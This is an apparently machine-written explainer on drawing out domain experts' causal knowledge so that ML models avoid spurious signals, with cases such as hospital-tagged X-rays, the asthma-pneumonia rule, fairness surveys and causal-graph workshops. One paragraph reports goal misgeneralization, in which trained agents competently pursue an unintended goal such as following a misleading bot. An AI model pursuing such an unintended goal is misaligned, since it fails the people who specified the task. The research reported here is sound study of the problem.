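# Eliciting domain experts' causal knowledge to keep models from relying on the wrong signals

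## Why training data cannot show which signals are legitimate

A machine-learning model learns to predict an answer from whatever features go along with it in the training examples. Some of these features are the evidence its developers had in mind. Others may be *spurious signals*, which predict the answer in the training data but which the model should not rely on, such as the tag a hospital puts on its X-rays. People who know the subject, such as radiologists or nurses, can often tell the two apart even if they know nothing about machine learning. *Elicitation* is a structured procedure for drawing out and recording what these experts know, so that developers can use it to choose a model's inputs, train it and test it. Developers need this knowledge because the training data cannot show which signals are legitimate, as the following invented example illustrates.

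Suppose two hospitals pool 800 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a lung disease. One of the hospitals sees most of the sick patients and tags its images. An anatomy rule answers "diseased" when the lung shows a certain shadow. A tag rule ignores the lung and answers "diseased" when the image carries the tag. Each rule is right on 760 images, or 95%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 76 images, and each is right on 38 of those, so the data give no reason to prefer the anatomy rule. Testing the rules on held-out images would not help, because the tag is correlated with the disease in those images too. Adding 80,000 images from the same hospitals would only give the same percentages more precisely.

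At a third hospital, which tags half of its patients whatever their condition, the anatomy rule stays at 95% and the tag rule drops to 50%, no better than a coin toss. A model that had learned the tag rule was using a *shortcut*, a decision rule built on a spurious signal, which works in training but fails when the signal no longer predicts the answer. The change of hospital is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

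Grouping the original 800 images by disease and tag does separate the two rules. There are 380 tagged diseased patients, 20 untagged diseased, 20 tagged healthy and 380 untagged healthy. The tag rule is wrong on every image in the two small groups, so its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, is 0%, compared with 95% for the anatomy rule. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) similarly groups examples by every combination of label and spurious attribute, and measures reliance on the shortcut as the gap between the worst group's error and the average error. But the images don't show which attribute to group by, and the anatomy rule comes out ahead only because somebody chose the tag. Grouping by disease and lung shadow instead reverses the result, giving the anatomy rule 0% in its worst group and the tag rule 95%.

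*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects pooled data in general. For any account of where the data came from, some other account fits equally well and has different stable features. The paper's example has two yes-or-no features and a label, with data pooled in equal parts from two settings. In the first account, feature A determines the label with 75% reliability, and feature B is a copy of the label, accurate 80% of the time in one setting and 90% in the other. In the second account, feature B determines the label with 85% reliability, and feature A is the copy, accurate 80% of the time in the first setting and 70% in the second. Both accounts produce exactly the same pooled frequencies, but the feature that will still work in a new setting is A under the first account and B under the second.

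They also tried it on coloured images of handwritten digits. The legitimate feature was the digit's shape in one dataset and its colour in the other. A method that tries to infer the settings scored 67.2% on shifted test images when shape was legitimate and 17.8% when colour was. A method given each image's setting scored 66.4% and 84.7%. The first method did well on the shape dataset because its built-in assumption about what legitimate features look like happened to fit, not because it had discovered the legitimate feature.

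Labels for the settings add information, but they help only if the spurious signals behave differently from one setting to another. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, showed for a simplified statistical model that if those signals behave alike in every setting, the stable features can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data. A few diverse settings can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. Twenty hospitals that all tag their sickest patients, for example, would be little better than one. They also constructed cases where the data do determine the stable features but, if an unproven assumption about computational hardness holds, no efficient algorithm can find them.

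Something very close to the invented example has happened with real X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A neural network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

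Their most telling experiment varied the strength of the false clue. They drew training sets of equal size, with the same overall rate of pneumonia, and changed only how the cases fell between the two hospitals. With equal rates the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, which makes its figures rough, though not rough enough to explain a gap of that size. So the ordinary test score went up as the model got worse. Cropping out the tag would not have solved it either. A network trained to name the hospital did respond to the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions of the picture also gave the hospital away. (Researchers have since studied the same problem with tagged X-rays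 of knees.)

Systems that act can go wrong in the same way as systems that classify. In *goal misgeneralization*, a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though its training signal was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. An expert bot that knew the order accompanied it, so throughout training, following the bot earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent still navigated the obstacles well, but it followed the bot and repeatedly collected penalties. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it simply broke down and got stuck. Another agent, trained on the video game CoinRun, learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin.

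### The asthma rule

The best-known case of experts catching a bad signal comes from the mid-1990s. A large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight. Another method was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

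Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project whose models associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model relying on this pattern could have recommended sending them home. The project team decided against using the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but the team could correct its asthma weight by hand. They could have patched the asthma problem in the networks too, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody could see.

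Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found evidence that the worry was justified. They trained a readable and more accurate kind of model on one of the old datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model adds up separate contributions from each feature and from a few pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each contribution on a graph. Asthma again appeared to protect patients, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the old rules had missed. The researchers again suspected that early and aggressive care was the reason.

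The 2015 paper states the explanation as fact, but the doctors were less certain. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting, and that they thought it over and said this was probably what had happened. They added that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. None of the 46 features records the treatment a patient received after admission, so the dataset could not have confirmed the explanation, which came from people who knew how the hospitals worked.

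Other patient groups show similar patterns, which treatment may not fully explain. In *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a pooled analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, the odds of death were 22% lower for those with asthma. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* followed people with severe sepsis. After statistical adjustment, mortality was lower among those with stable asthma, but those in an acute attack had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care. A clinician would also notice that a single yes-or-no column for "asthma" combines these two groups, but a model could not.

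Even if people accept the explanation, someone has to decide what the model should do instead. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing such models, sets asthma to average risk and calls this conservative, since one could argue for a higher figure. If nearly all asthmatic patients received fast care, the records contain few who did not, so the correct figure has to come from another source.

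### Why "causal" and "spurious" are too coarse

By the doctors' account, asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying of pneumonia in those hospitals because it led to faster and more intensive care. The correlation was therefore not spurious. But the model's predictions would have been used to decide who received that care. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of those predictions would have removed the care that made them low-risk.

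A *causal graph*, a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops, makes this easier to see. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) recommends that medical researchers use such graphs to make their assumptions open to dispute. For the pneumonia patients, one arrow runs from asthma to intensive care and another from intensive care to survival, while a separate arrow from asthma to death represents the direct harm of asthma. Intensive care is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. The model's training data reflected only the combined effect of the two routes, but deciding whom to admit requires knowing the effect of the harmful route alone.

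A *confounder* is a variable that causes two others and so makes them correlate. Castro and colleagues give the example of sunlight, which damages skin cells and also raises vitamin D. Vitamin D levels therefore predict skin damage, but taking a supplement would not affect the skin. In the X-ray example, the hospital is the confounder, since it determines both the tag and the mix of patients. (Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" loosely for the spurious signal itself; *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) advises against this.) Mediators and confounders produce the same pattern in the data: two variables correlate, and the correlation disappears once the third is held fixed. Statistics on those three variables therefore cannot show which variable causes which.

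An *anti-causal feature* is an effect of the thing being predicted. Melanoma changes how skin looks, so a model that predicts a biopsy result from a photograph infers the cause from its effect, much as a doctor does from symptoms. Castro and colleagues test the direction by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. Editing the photograph would not change a biopsy result, but it might change a dermatologist's label of "suspicious" if that label was written down after looking at the photograph. The same photograph can therefore be a cause or an effect of what the model predicts, depending on how the clinic produced its labels, which is a question for the people who worked there.

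### Three different complaints

People who object to a signal may mean that it does not cause the answer, that it is not stable across settings, or that the model is not permitted to use it. These objections are easy to confuse because they often apply to the same signal, as with the hospital tag. But enough signals are open to only one or two of them that the distinction matters.

In statistics, a signal is spurious if it does not cause the outcome being predicted, but this definition alone rules out too many useful signals. Bell and Wang (2026) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that the height of the tide and the brightness of the night correlate only because both depend on the phase of the moon. Yet one would predict the other fairly well as long as there is a moon. The definition would also rule out nearly all diagnosis from symptoms, because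 symptoms are effects of disease.

*Not stable* is closer to what engineers worry about. But no correlation survives every conceivable change, so this definition requires a list of the settings in which the correlation should hold, and Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely give one. A stable correlation may also not be useful. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse, and it might pass a test at every hospital because they all use tubes. In an emergency department, it would then miss patients who had not yet been treated.

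Whether a signal is *not permitted* depends on the purpose, and sometimes on law or ethics. Bell and Wang note that online comments mentioning minority groups are abusive more often than others, but a filter that uses this fact will penalise people for mentioning who they are. A signal that is bad for one purpose can also be good for another. Caruana remarks that an insurer setting aside money for pneumonia patients would want the asthma pattern in its model, because it predicts deaths under the care that patients actually get. Likewise, the background of a photograph is a legitimate clue for sorting birds by where they live, but not for recognising a water bird by its body.

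Machine-learning researchers conflate these meanings. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and sorted them by why the researchers seemed to object to a correlation, allowing more than one reason per paper. In 44% of papers the objection was that the correlation fails to generalize to new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does harm, and in 18% that a human would not use it. Only 12 papers, 4%, relied on a causal definition. Failure to generalize concerns stability. Irrelevance, harm and unlikeness to human judgment mostly concern permission, because they depend on what somebody thinks the model ought to use.

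Later papers still define spurious correlations differently. *UNMASK* (2026), on text classifiers, counts any attribute whose presence changes the probability of a label, which would include a shadow on the lung as well as a tag. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), on the memory of AI agents, requires that no real causal relationship lie behind the association, so the asthma rule would not count as spurious. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls a correlation spurious if it would surprise a model given the broad data it saw earlier in its training. An expert asked only whether a signal is "spurious" could answer in any of these senses, and the developer would not know which.

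Collecting more data from the same source makes estimates of the correlations already in it more precise. An expert can explain how those correlations arose, and can say whether they will hold where the model will be used and whether the model's purpose allows it to rely on them.

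## Choosing what to ask experts, and which experts to ask

If a developer had asked doctors which of the 46 features in the pneumonia records are relevant to a patient's risk of dying, the doctors would rightly have included asthma, and the model would still have treated asthma as protective. If the developer had asked whether asthma raises or lowers the risk, the doctors' answer would have contradicted the model. Neither question would help with chest X-rays, because the inputs are pixels and radiologists have no opinion about individual pixels.

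### The forms an answer can take

An expert can describe the inputs in general by listing the features a model may use, giving the direction of an effect, drawing a causal graph, naming a change that should not affect the prediction, or writing a short description of each class. An expert can also annotate a single example by highlighting a *rationale*, the part that justifies its label, such as a few words in a review. If the example is an image, the expert can draw a *mask*, a map that marks which parts of an input count as relevant or irrelevant. The expert can also edit an example so that the right answer changes.

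A general answer covers more cases for the time it takes. "Asthma does not protect against pneumonia" applies to every patient in the old dataset, while a mask applies to only one image. But most general answers need named inputs, such as asthma, and pixels don't have names.

The form of an expert's answer also affects where the developer can use it. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four places: the training data, the structure of the model, the learning procedure and the check on the finished model. For instance, edited examples can go into the training data, while a mask usually becomes a penalty during learning.

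Few studies measure how long experts take. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, had 329 people rate how fair it is to use each of eight features in bail decisions. The ratings and background questions together took 5.2 minutes on average, or 39 seconds per feature. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, had people compare 14 pairs of defendants, which took a median of 18.5 minutes, or about 80 seconds per pair. Both studies collected quick opinions from members of the public, and a doctor who has to give reasons would need longer.

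| Form of answer | What the expert does | Time | What the developer can do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed or forbidden features | Marks each input as usable or not | Under a minute per feature for a bare opinion, several with reasons | Remove inputs before training | Other inputs reveal the forbidden one |
| Direction of an effect | Says whether the outcome becomes more or less likely as a feature rises | Similar to a list | Force the model to follow that direction | Both extremes are dangerous, as with body temperature |
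| Causal graph | Draws arrows from causes to effects | Grows with the number of pairs: 45 for 10 variables, 1,035 for 46 | Find confounders and mediators, then choose inputs | Experts disagree or forget a variable |
| Change that should not matter | Names a change that should leave the answer alone | Minutes to state, about 80 seconds per pair to try on cases | Add an *invariance constraint*, a training requirement that predictions not change when a named attribute changes | The attribute carries real information |
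| Highlights or masks | Marks the words or regions that justify a label | Grows with the number of examples | Penalise reliance on everything else | The marked region contains a spurious signal |
| Edited examples | Changes an example just enough to change its label, or changes only something irrelevant | Usually longer per example than marking | Add the pairs to training or test data | The edits leave traces that a model can learn |
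| Description of each class | Writes down what distinguishes the classes | One short session for a few classes | Write rules or instruct annotators | Experts leave out what they cannot put into words |

Combining two forms of expert input can help. A mask drawn around a collapsed lung may include the chest tube, so the model can still use the tube as a shortcut. A written description of the class that mentions untreated patients, who have no tube, would alert the developer to the problem.

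### What researchers ask in practice

Kerrigan, Hullman and Bertini (2021), in *A Survey of Domain Knowledge Elicitation in Applied Machine Learning*, examined 28 papers in which researchers consulted experts to improve a model. They divided the papers into 73 "elicitation paths", each a distinct combination of purpose, type of knowledge, procedure and use. Researchers most often asked how features relate to one another, for example which arrows belong in a graph (14 paths), followed by background knowledge (12) and the relevance of features (10). They asked experts to explain a label in only two paths, and asked for the direction of an effect, the question that would have exposed the asthma rule, in only one.

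None of the survey's 16 categories of knowledge covers whether a model should be allowed to use a feature. The closest is relevance, which is whether a feature is important for the task, but an expert could call a feature important without thinking that a model should use it.

The papers often left out how the researchers got the experts' answers. Kerrigan and colleagues could not tell whether the expert had filled in a form, attended a meeting or used a program for 24 paths, a third of the total. They found no mention of any check on the answers for 55 paths. The gaps were largest where answers fed directly into an algorithm to build the model itself, with the medium missing for 15 of those 28 paths. The sample is small and partly came from suggestions on social media, so these shares are a rough guide to the field.

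Other disciplines have standard procedures for this work. In Delphi, for example, experts answer separately, see each other's answers without names, and then revise their own. Only one of the 28 papers named such a protocol. Experts tend to be overconfident and to stick close to the first figure they hear, yet only five papers mentioned such biases. Kerrigan and colleagues also point to evidence that people find it easier to say whether one thing affects another than to say how strongly, so it makes sense for a questionnaire to ask whether an effect exists before asking how strong it is.

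Some researchers have built tools to gather experts' knowledge more systematically. *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (2021) presents Ziva, an interface that collects knowledge about text in several forms, not just labels. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman surveyed visual tools for drawing on experts' knowledge and found gaps in how far claims about these tools generalize.

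### Who counts as an expert

Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 machine-learning papers, nearly all of which referred to experts. In 51 of the papers, they found no explicit criterion for who counted as an expert or a non-expert. One project's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Experts mostly supplied or labelled data. They found only four cases where experts helped choose variables and four where experts helped decide what a system should predict. Because Díaz and Smith searched for papers with terms such as "domain expert" in the title, they call their findings a snapshot.

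A developer looking for spurious signals needs people who saw how those signals got into the data, and degrees don't reliably identify those people. A technician is more likely than a radiologist to know why one hospital's images contain a metal token, even though the radiologist knows which shadows indicate disease. Developers tend to overlook the people who collect data. Díaz and Smith cite earlier research in which AI developers treated field workers as mere data collectors, although the workers understood problems in the data that the developers did not.

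People affected by a system's decisions may also notice things that professionals miss. In the survey of 329 people, those who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points less fair on a seven-point scale than other respondents did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points less fair. Only about 48 respondents had attended a hearing, and the survey did not record their role in it. It also cannot show that attending changed their minds.

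Political views mattered more broadly. On a five-step scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative", each step towards conservative went with a rise of 0.24 points in the average fairness rating. But Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that political groups ranked the eight features in almost the same order. A panel's politics may therefore have little effect on how it ranks features, though they do affect how many it forbids.

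### Asking what a model may use

Whether a model may use a feature is partly a moral question, unlike the factual question of whether the feature causes the outcome. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans both questions about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Some American judges consult it when they decide on bail.

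Respondents rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS uses. They also rated each kind on eight properties. Four were whether the information was reliable, relevant, private and within the person's control. The other four were whether it could cause the person to breach bail, whether using it could create a vicious cycle, whether using it could harm legally protected groups, and whether membership of such a group could cause it.

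The researchers report detailed results for the 196 respondents they recruited on a crowdwork site. Of these, 95% thought it fair to use the defendant's current charges, and 94% the defendant's own criminal record. Only 30% said the same of neighbourhood safety, 26% of the criminal records of family and friends, and 21% of education. On personality they split 46% to 44%. A majority judged five of the ten kinds of information unfair, although none of the ten directly recorded race or gender.

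The disagreement seemed to come mainly from differing beliefs about the features. One simple classifier predicted respondents' verdicts of fair or unfair with 88% accuracy from only their ratings of the eight properties, so most respondents appeared to weigh the properties similarly. But they disagreed about which features had which properties, especially the causal properties. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), none of the ten features reached 0.5 on whether it causes the outcome. Pooling lay opinions therefore looks like a poor way to build a causal graph.

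Perceived relevance had the strongest effect. Each extra point multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for causing the outcome. The literature review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) also lists relevance, causing the outcome and reliability as the most important considerations.

Albach (2021), in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, repeated the bail survey and added five other areas: child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. Across all versions, 2,157 people took part. Agreement on fairness was again low, with only 10 of 56 features scoring above 0.5. Relevance alone often predicted fairness judgments as well as all eight properties did. Albach suspected that respondents had read "relevant" as either "fair" or "makes the decision more accurate", and ran a version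 that asked about accuracy instead. With some exceptions, the accuracy rating alone predicted fairness judgments better than any combination of the other seven properties.

This is a problem for anyone trying to remove shortcuts. The hospital tag improves accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the data, so people who approve of whatever improves accuracy might approve of the tag. They need to know where the accuracy was measured.

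One remedy is to ask whether a model may use a feature under stated conditions. In an earlier procedure, which *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) sets out formally, people judge whether a feature is fair to use before they know its effects, then if it makes predictions more accurate, and then if it widens the gap between groups. According to Albach, approval in the original bail study rose slightly when people learned that a feature improved accuracy and fell noticeably when they learned that it made Black people more likely to get a high-risk score. *Algorithmic Fairness* warns that such judgments can reflect respondents' own prejudices and may change as people learn more.

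People's reasons are worth recording along with their votes. Nguyen and colleagues found that 91.5% of their 234 participants would let a tool that predicts reoffending use criminal history, while 35.5% would allow age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. In written comments, some argued that a younger person deserved a higher risk score for being less mature. Another pointed out that an older person's conviction might be 20 years old. A developer could address that concern by giving the model the conviction date, which a vote on age alone would not have suggested.

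Discussion does not always settle such differences. In an experiment Albach describes, groups of three voted on features, discussed them and voted again, but there was still no consensus on some features. In those cases the developer can record the split, but someone with the authority to decide has to do so.

### Knowledge that experts cannot state

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people use but cannot put into words. A radiologist may sense that a lung looks wrong before finding the reason. If a developer asks only for a list of features, the radiologist may give the textbook list and leave out the cues that guided the diagnosis.

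Researchers can get closer to those cues by watching experts work or by having them think aloud over real cases. Kerrigan and colleagues found only three paths that used observation and two that used thinking aloud. Díaz and Smith mention a project on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which clinicians made decisions in simulations, relying on experience instead of written guidelines. Experts can also show what they cannot describe by marking or editing examples, though a highlight made after a decision may record a justification that played no part in it.

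High-dimensional data, such as images with thousands of pixels, adds a further difficulty, because a surgeon can name the gallbladder but a developer needs to know which group of pixels shows it. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether software can find such groups of pixels, words or measurements. The researchers worked with specialists on six datasets: gallbladder operations, chest X-rays, maps of matter in the universe, exploding stars and other changing objects in the sky, politeness in four languages, and emotions in online comments.

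For two of the datasets, the benchmark compares the software's groups with outlined regions. Surgeons outlined the organs in the operation images. For the X-rays, a trained model outlined anatomical structures that radiologists use in their reports, because the researchers found no dataset with both diagnoses and outlines. For the other four datasets, experts helped define a formula for scoring how good a group is. In the emotion dataset, words score well if they lie close to emotions on a standard psychological chart. "Puppy" may appear often in joyful comments, but Jin and colleagues count it as spurious because people can also write about puppies in anger or sadness.

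Where outlines exist, the score for a group is the area it shares with the best-matching expert region, divided by the total area the two cover. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. Each pixel then gets the average score of all the groups that contain it, or zero if none does. The image's score is the average over all its pixels.

Existing methods did poorly. On the chest X-rays, the best one, which merges similar neighbouring pixels, scored 0.342. On the surgery images, the best segmentation program scored 0.364, but treating the whole image as one group scored 0.465. Under the scoring formula, an undivided image's score is the share of the image that the largest expert region covers, so one large organ is enough to beat a program that separates the image into several regions. In the star data, clustering reached 0.262, while cutting the series into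 equal slices never passed 0.056.

Software of this kind could propose regions for experts to accept or correct, which might be faster than drawing them by hand. But a region with a perfect score could still be unsafe to use, because an accurate outline of a lung can contain a chest tube. Jin and colleagues leave it to future work to train models on the features that match expert knowledge and measure those models' accuracy.

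### Dividing 20 hours

The following invented budget gives a developer 20 hours of experts' time for each of two tasks: predicting deaths from pneumonia records with 46 named features, and detecting lung disease in X-rays from two hospitals. An hour-long meeting of two people counts as two hours.

| Work | Patient records | X-rays |
|---|---:|---:|
| Staff explain how the data arose | 3 | 2 |
| Feature list with directions and reasons | 5 | 0 |
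| Causal graph | 6 | 0 |
| Class descriptions and known false clues | 0 | 2 |
| Masks | 0 | 10 |
| Changes that should not matter | 0 | 1 |
| Edited images | 0 | 2 |
| Patients' views on permission | 2 | 0 |
| Settling disagreements | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewing the trained model | 2 | 2 |

For the patient records, a ward nurse and a records clerk first explain how patients move through the hospital and when staff fill in each column. Two doctors then go through the 46 features separately, at about three minutes each, and compare their answers. A full graph would mean considering 1,035 pairs, so the doctors draw one together for only the ten most doubtful variables, which takes three hours at four minutes for each of the 45 pairs. Four former patients spend half an hour each considering whether the hospital may use features such as age.

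For the X-rays, a technician from each hospital describes the tags, machines and image processing. Two radiologists write short descriptions of the diseases and list false clues such as tubes. They then mark 250 images, including 50 that both mark so the developer can measure their agreement. This makes 300 masks, which take ten hours at two minutes each. In another two hours, they can check 24 edited images, for example with the tag removed, to confirm that the diagnosis still holds.

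Two minutes per mask is a guess, so the developer should time the first ten images. If a mask takes six minutes, the radiologists will finish only 100 in ten hours, and they may do better to draw rough boxes or to correct software-generated outlines.

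## Drawing a causal graph with experts and checking it

In the invented budget, two doctors had three hours to draw a causal graph of ten doubtful variables from the pneumonia records. Without guidance, they would probably draw the arrows they felt sure of and stop when the picture looked complete. The developer could not then tell whether a missing arrow meant "no effect" or "nobody thought about it". Researchers who draw graphs with experts follow a more careful procedure, which a pneumonia graph with six variables is enough to illustrate.

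### The pneumonia graph, step by step

The doctors' explanation of the asthma rule is real, but the meeting described here is invented. The group first defines the outcome as death within 30 days of arrival, because "high risk" could mean different things to a doctor and a hospital manager. They also write down which patients and which hospital the graph describes, since its arrows may be wrong elsewhere. De Paepe, Gibby and colleagues (2025), in *Building causal models in pain research*, spent considerable time on such definitions. Defining every variable also exposed overlaps, for example between "pain anxiety" and "pain-related fear".

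Everyone then lists variables separately, because people in a group tend to defer to the most senior person. Both doctors write down asthma and the severity of the illness on arrival. A ward nurse adds how long the patient waited before coming in and whether the patient went to intensive care. The doctors had left out intensive care because they were listing facts about patients, not about the hospital. The group includes it even though none of the 46 columns records it. *Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022) advises experts to choose variables without regard to the available data, and to make them specific, such as "years of schooling" instead of "education".

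Next, the group puts the variables in time order: asthma, delay, severity, intensive care, death. This is usually easier than agreeing on causes, and it saves work because only ten of the 20 possible arrows between five variables run forward in time.

The group can add arrows one at a time, or start with all ten and remove those that nobody can defend. De Paepe and colleagues started with all the arrows and kept any they were unsure about. Keeping an arrow allows for an effect of any size, while removing it asserts that there is no direct effect. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest asking experts how confident they are that two variables are not causally related. The doctors remove the arrows from delay to intensive care and from delay to death, because they believe that a delay affects both only by making patients sicker by the time they arrive.

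The facilitator then asks what else could affect two of the listed variables. Someone says "age", which nobody had written down because it was so obvious. Age makes pneumonia more severe and makes death more likely at any given severity. One doctor adds that staff are slower to move very old patients to intensive care, but the other has never seen this. They keep the arrow from age to intensive care, mark it as disputed and record both opinions. Finally, experts who were not at the meeting review the graph and the written reason for each arrow.

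| Cause | Direct effects | Reasons recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Severity, death, intensive care (disputed) | Older patients are frailer; the doctors disagree about intensive care |
| Asthma | Delay, severity, intensive care, death | Patients watch their breathing and come in sooner; pneumonia is harder on their lungs; staff send them straight to intensive care; an asthma attack can kill |
| Delay | Severity | Untreated pneumonia gets worse |
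| Severity | Intensive care, death | Staff move the sickest patients; the sickest are likeliest to die |
| Intensive care | Death | Close monitoring and early treatment save lives |

Six variables form 15 pairs, so going through them at four minutes each would take an hour. The graph has arrows between 11 of the pairs. The four without an arrow are age and asthma, age and delay, delay and intensive care, and delay and death. These missing arrows are the doctors' strongest claims, and the ones that data can best contradict.

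### The COVID-19 project

Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2023) followed a similar procedure on a much larger scale in *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks*. They began mapping how the disease develops inside a patient in early 2020, when there were no large public datasets on COVID-19 patients and early reports often conflicted. Thirty-five experts, mostly from Australia, where there were few cases, gave 126 hours of their time in online meetings. Seven group workshops took 106 of those hours, and 15 follow-up meetings, mostly one-on-one, took the other 20.

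The project had three roles. The modellers knew how to build causal graphs and led the discussions. The medical experts supplied knowledge of the disease. The coordinators knew enough about both medicine and modelling to translate between the two groups, and also searched the literature.

Each workshop lasted two hours and involved 7 to 12 experts. The team brought a draft graph based on the literature, so the experts had something to criticise. This saved time, though a draft can also steer people towards the ideas of whoever drew it. The modeller first sought agreement on the question the graph should answer, then asked which factors mattered. The modeller asked for the direct causes and direct effects of each variable in turn. When somebody placed a new variable between two others, the modeller asked whether it replaced the old arrow between them.

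Experts sometimes said that two variables influenced each other. Because a causal graph cannot contain loops, the team noted the mutual influence but drew an arrow for only one direction, such as that of the earlier or stronger effect.

After each workshop, the team went over the recording and looked for gaps. They added rough probabilities to the graph, for example that a respiratory infection is very likely to activate the immune system, so they could check whether the graph accounted for typical courses of the illness. Eleven of the 15 follow-up meetings were used to review a graph from a workshop, and ten of those included experts who had not helped to draw it. The team then sent the graphs to all the participating experts before publication.

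The team began with surveys, including one of 100 questions, but experts often felt that the answers depended on details the questions left out. The team replaced the surveys with background reading and asked its questions in the workshops. None of the four partial graphs the team started with kept its original form. The graph of the immune system was so contentious that the team set it aside.

Agreement from new experts showed that a graph reflected more than the opinion of one workshop. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the graph was correct, because many of the experts had little direct experience of treating COVID-19 and were interpreting the same literature. The published graphs also leave out age, other illnesses and vaccination. Mascaro and colleagues argue that these factors affect the strength of the effects in the graph more than which variables the arrows connect, and that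 other researchers can add them. A developer looking for spurious signals has more reason to include them, because background factors like these are often confounders.

### Cheaper designs

Few developers could recruit 35 specialists. Rodrigues and colleagues recruited 20 participants for a single online workshop that lasted two and a half hours. It covered online consultations, in which patients and staff of the English health service exchange written messages. The participants were three patients, six health workers, six researchers, three officials who commission services and two people from industry. They worked in three mixed groups, each with a facilitator and the same prepared questions.

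The researchers had planned to start from a graph with every possible arrow and have participants remove some, but the groups spent their time naming confounders, and the researchers had to complete the arrows afterwards. The researchers then emailed the results to participants for comment.

The researchers had also drawn their own graphs from the literature. For the effect of online consultations on hospital use, they and the participants had both identified seven of the same confounders, including age and income. The researchers alone had identified six more, such as waiting times and the patient's gender, and the participants alone had identified two more, the patient's command of English and digital skills. The final graph included all 15.

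Interviews are another option. In *Central venous catheter infections*, Schults, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied infections from tubes placed in large veins. They interviewed 11 doctors and nurses for about 45 minutes each, then presented the findings to a workshop of 17 people. Interviews are easier to fit around hospital shifts and avoid group pressure, but someone then has to reconcile the answers.

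Schults and colleagues' graph of 30 variables separates bacteria in the blood from the diagnosis of an infection. A diagnosis also depends on whether staff take a blood sample and how well the test works, so a model trained to predict diagnoses would partly learn how staff behave. But they left out staffing levels and hospital resources to keep the graph readable, and they acknowledge that this could leave confounding between hospitals. Leaving out hospital-level variables would have removed the most important variable in the X-ray example, where the hospital itself was the confounder.

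De Paepe and colleagues kept their sources of knowledge separate for longer. They studied whether problems with executive functioning, which includes the ability to switch between tasks, cause severe chronic pain to persist. Eight researchers drew one graph over two half-days. Seven people with chronic pain listed factors in a separate two-hour meeting, so that everyone would feel free to speak. The team drew a third graph from five published studies.

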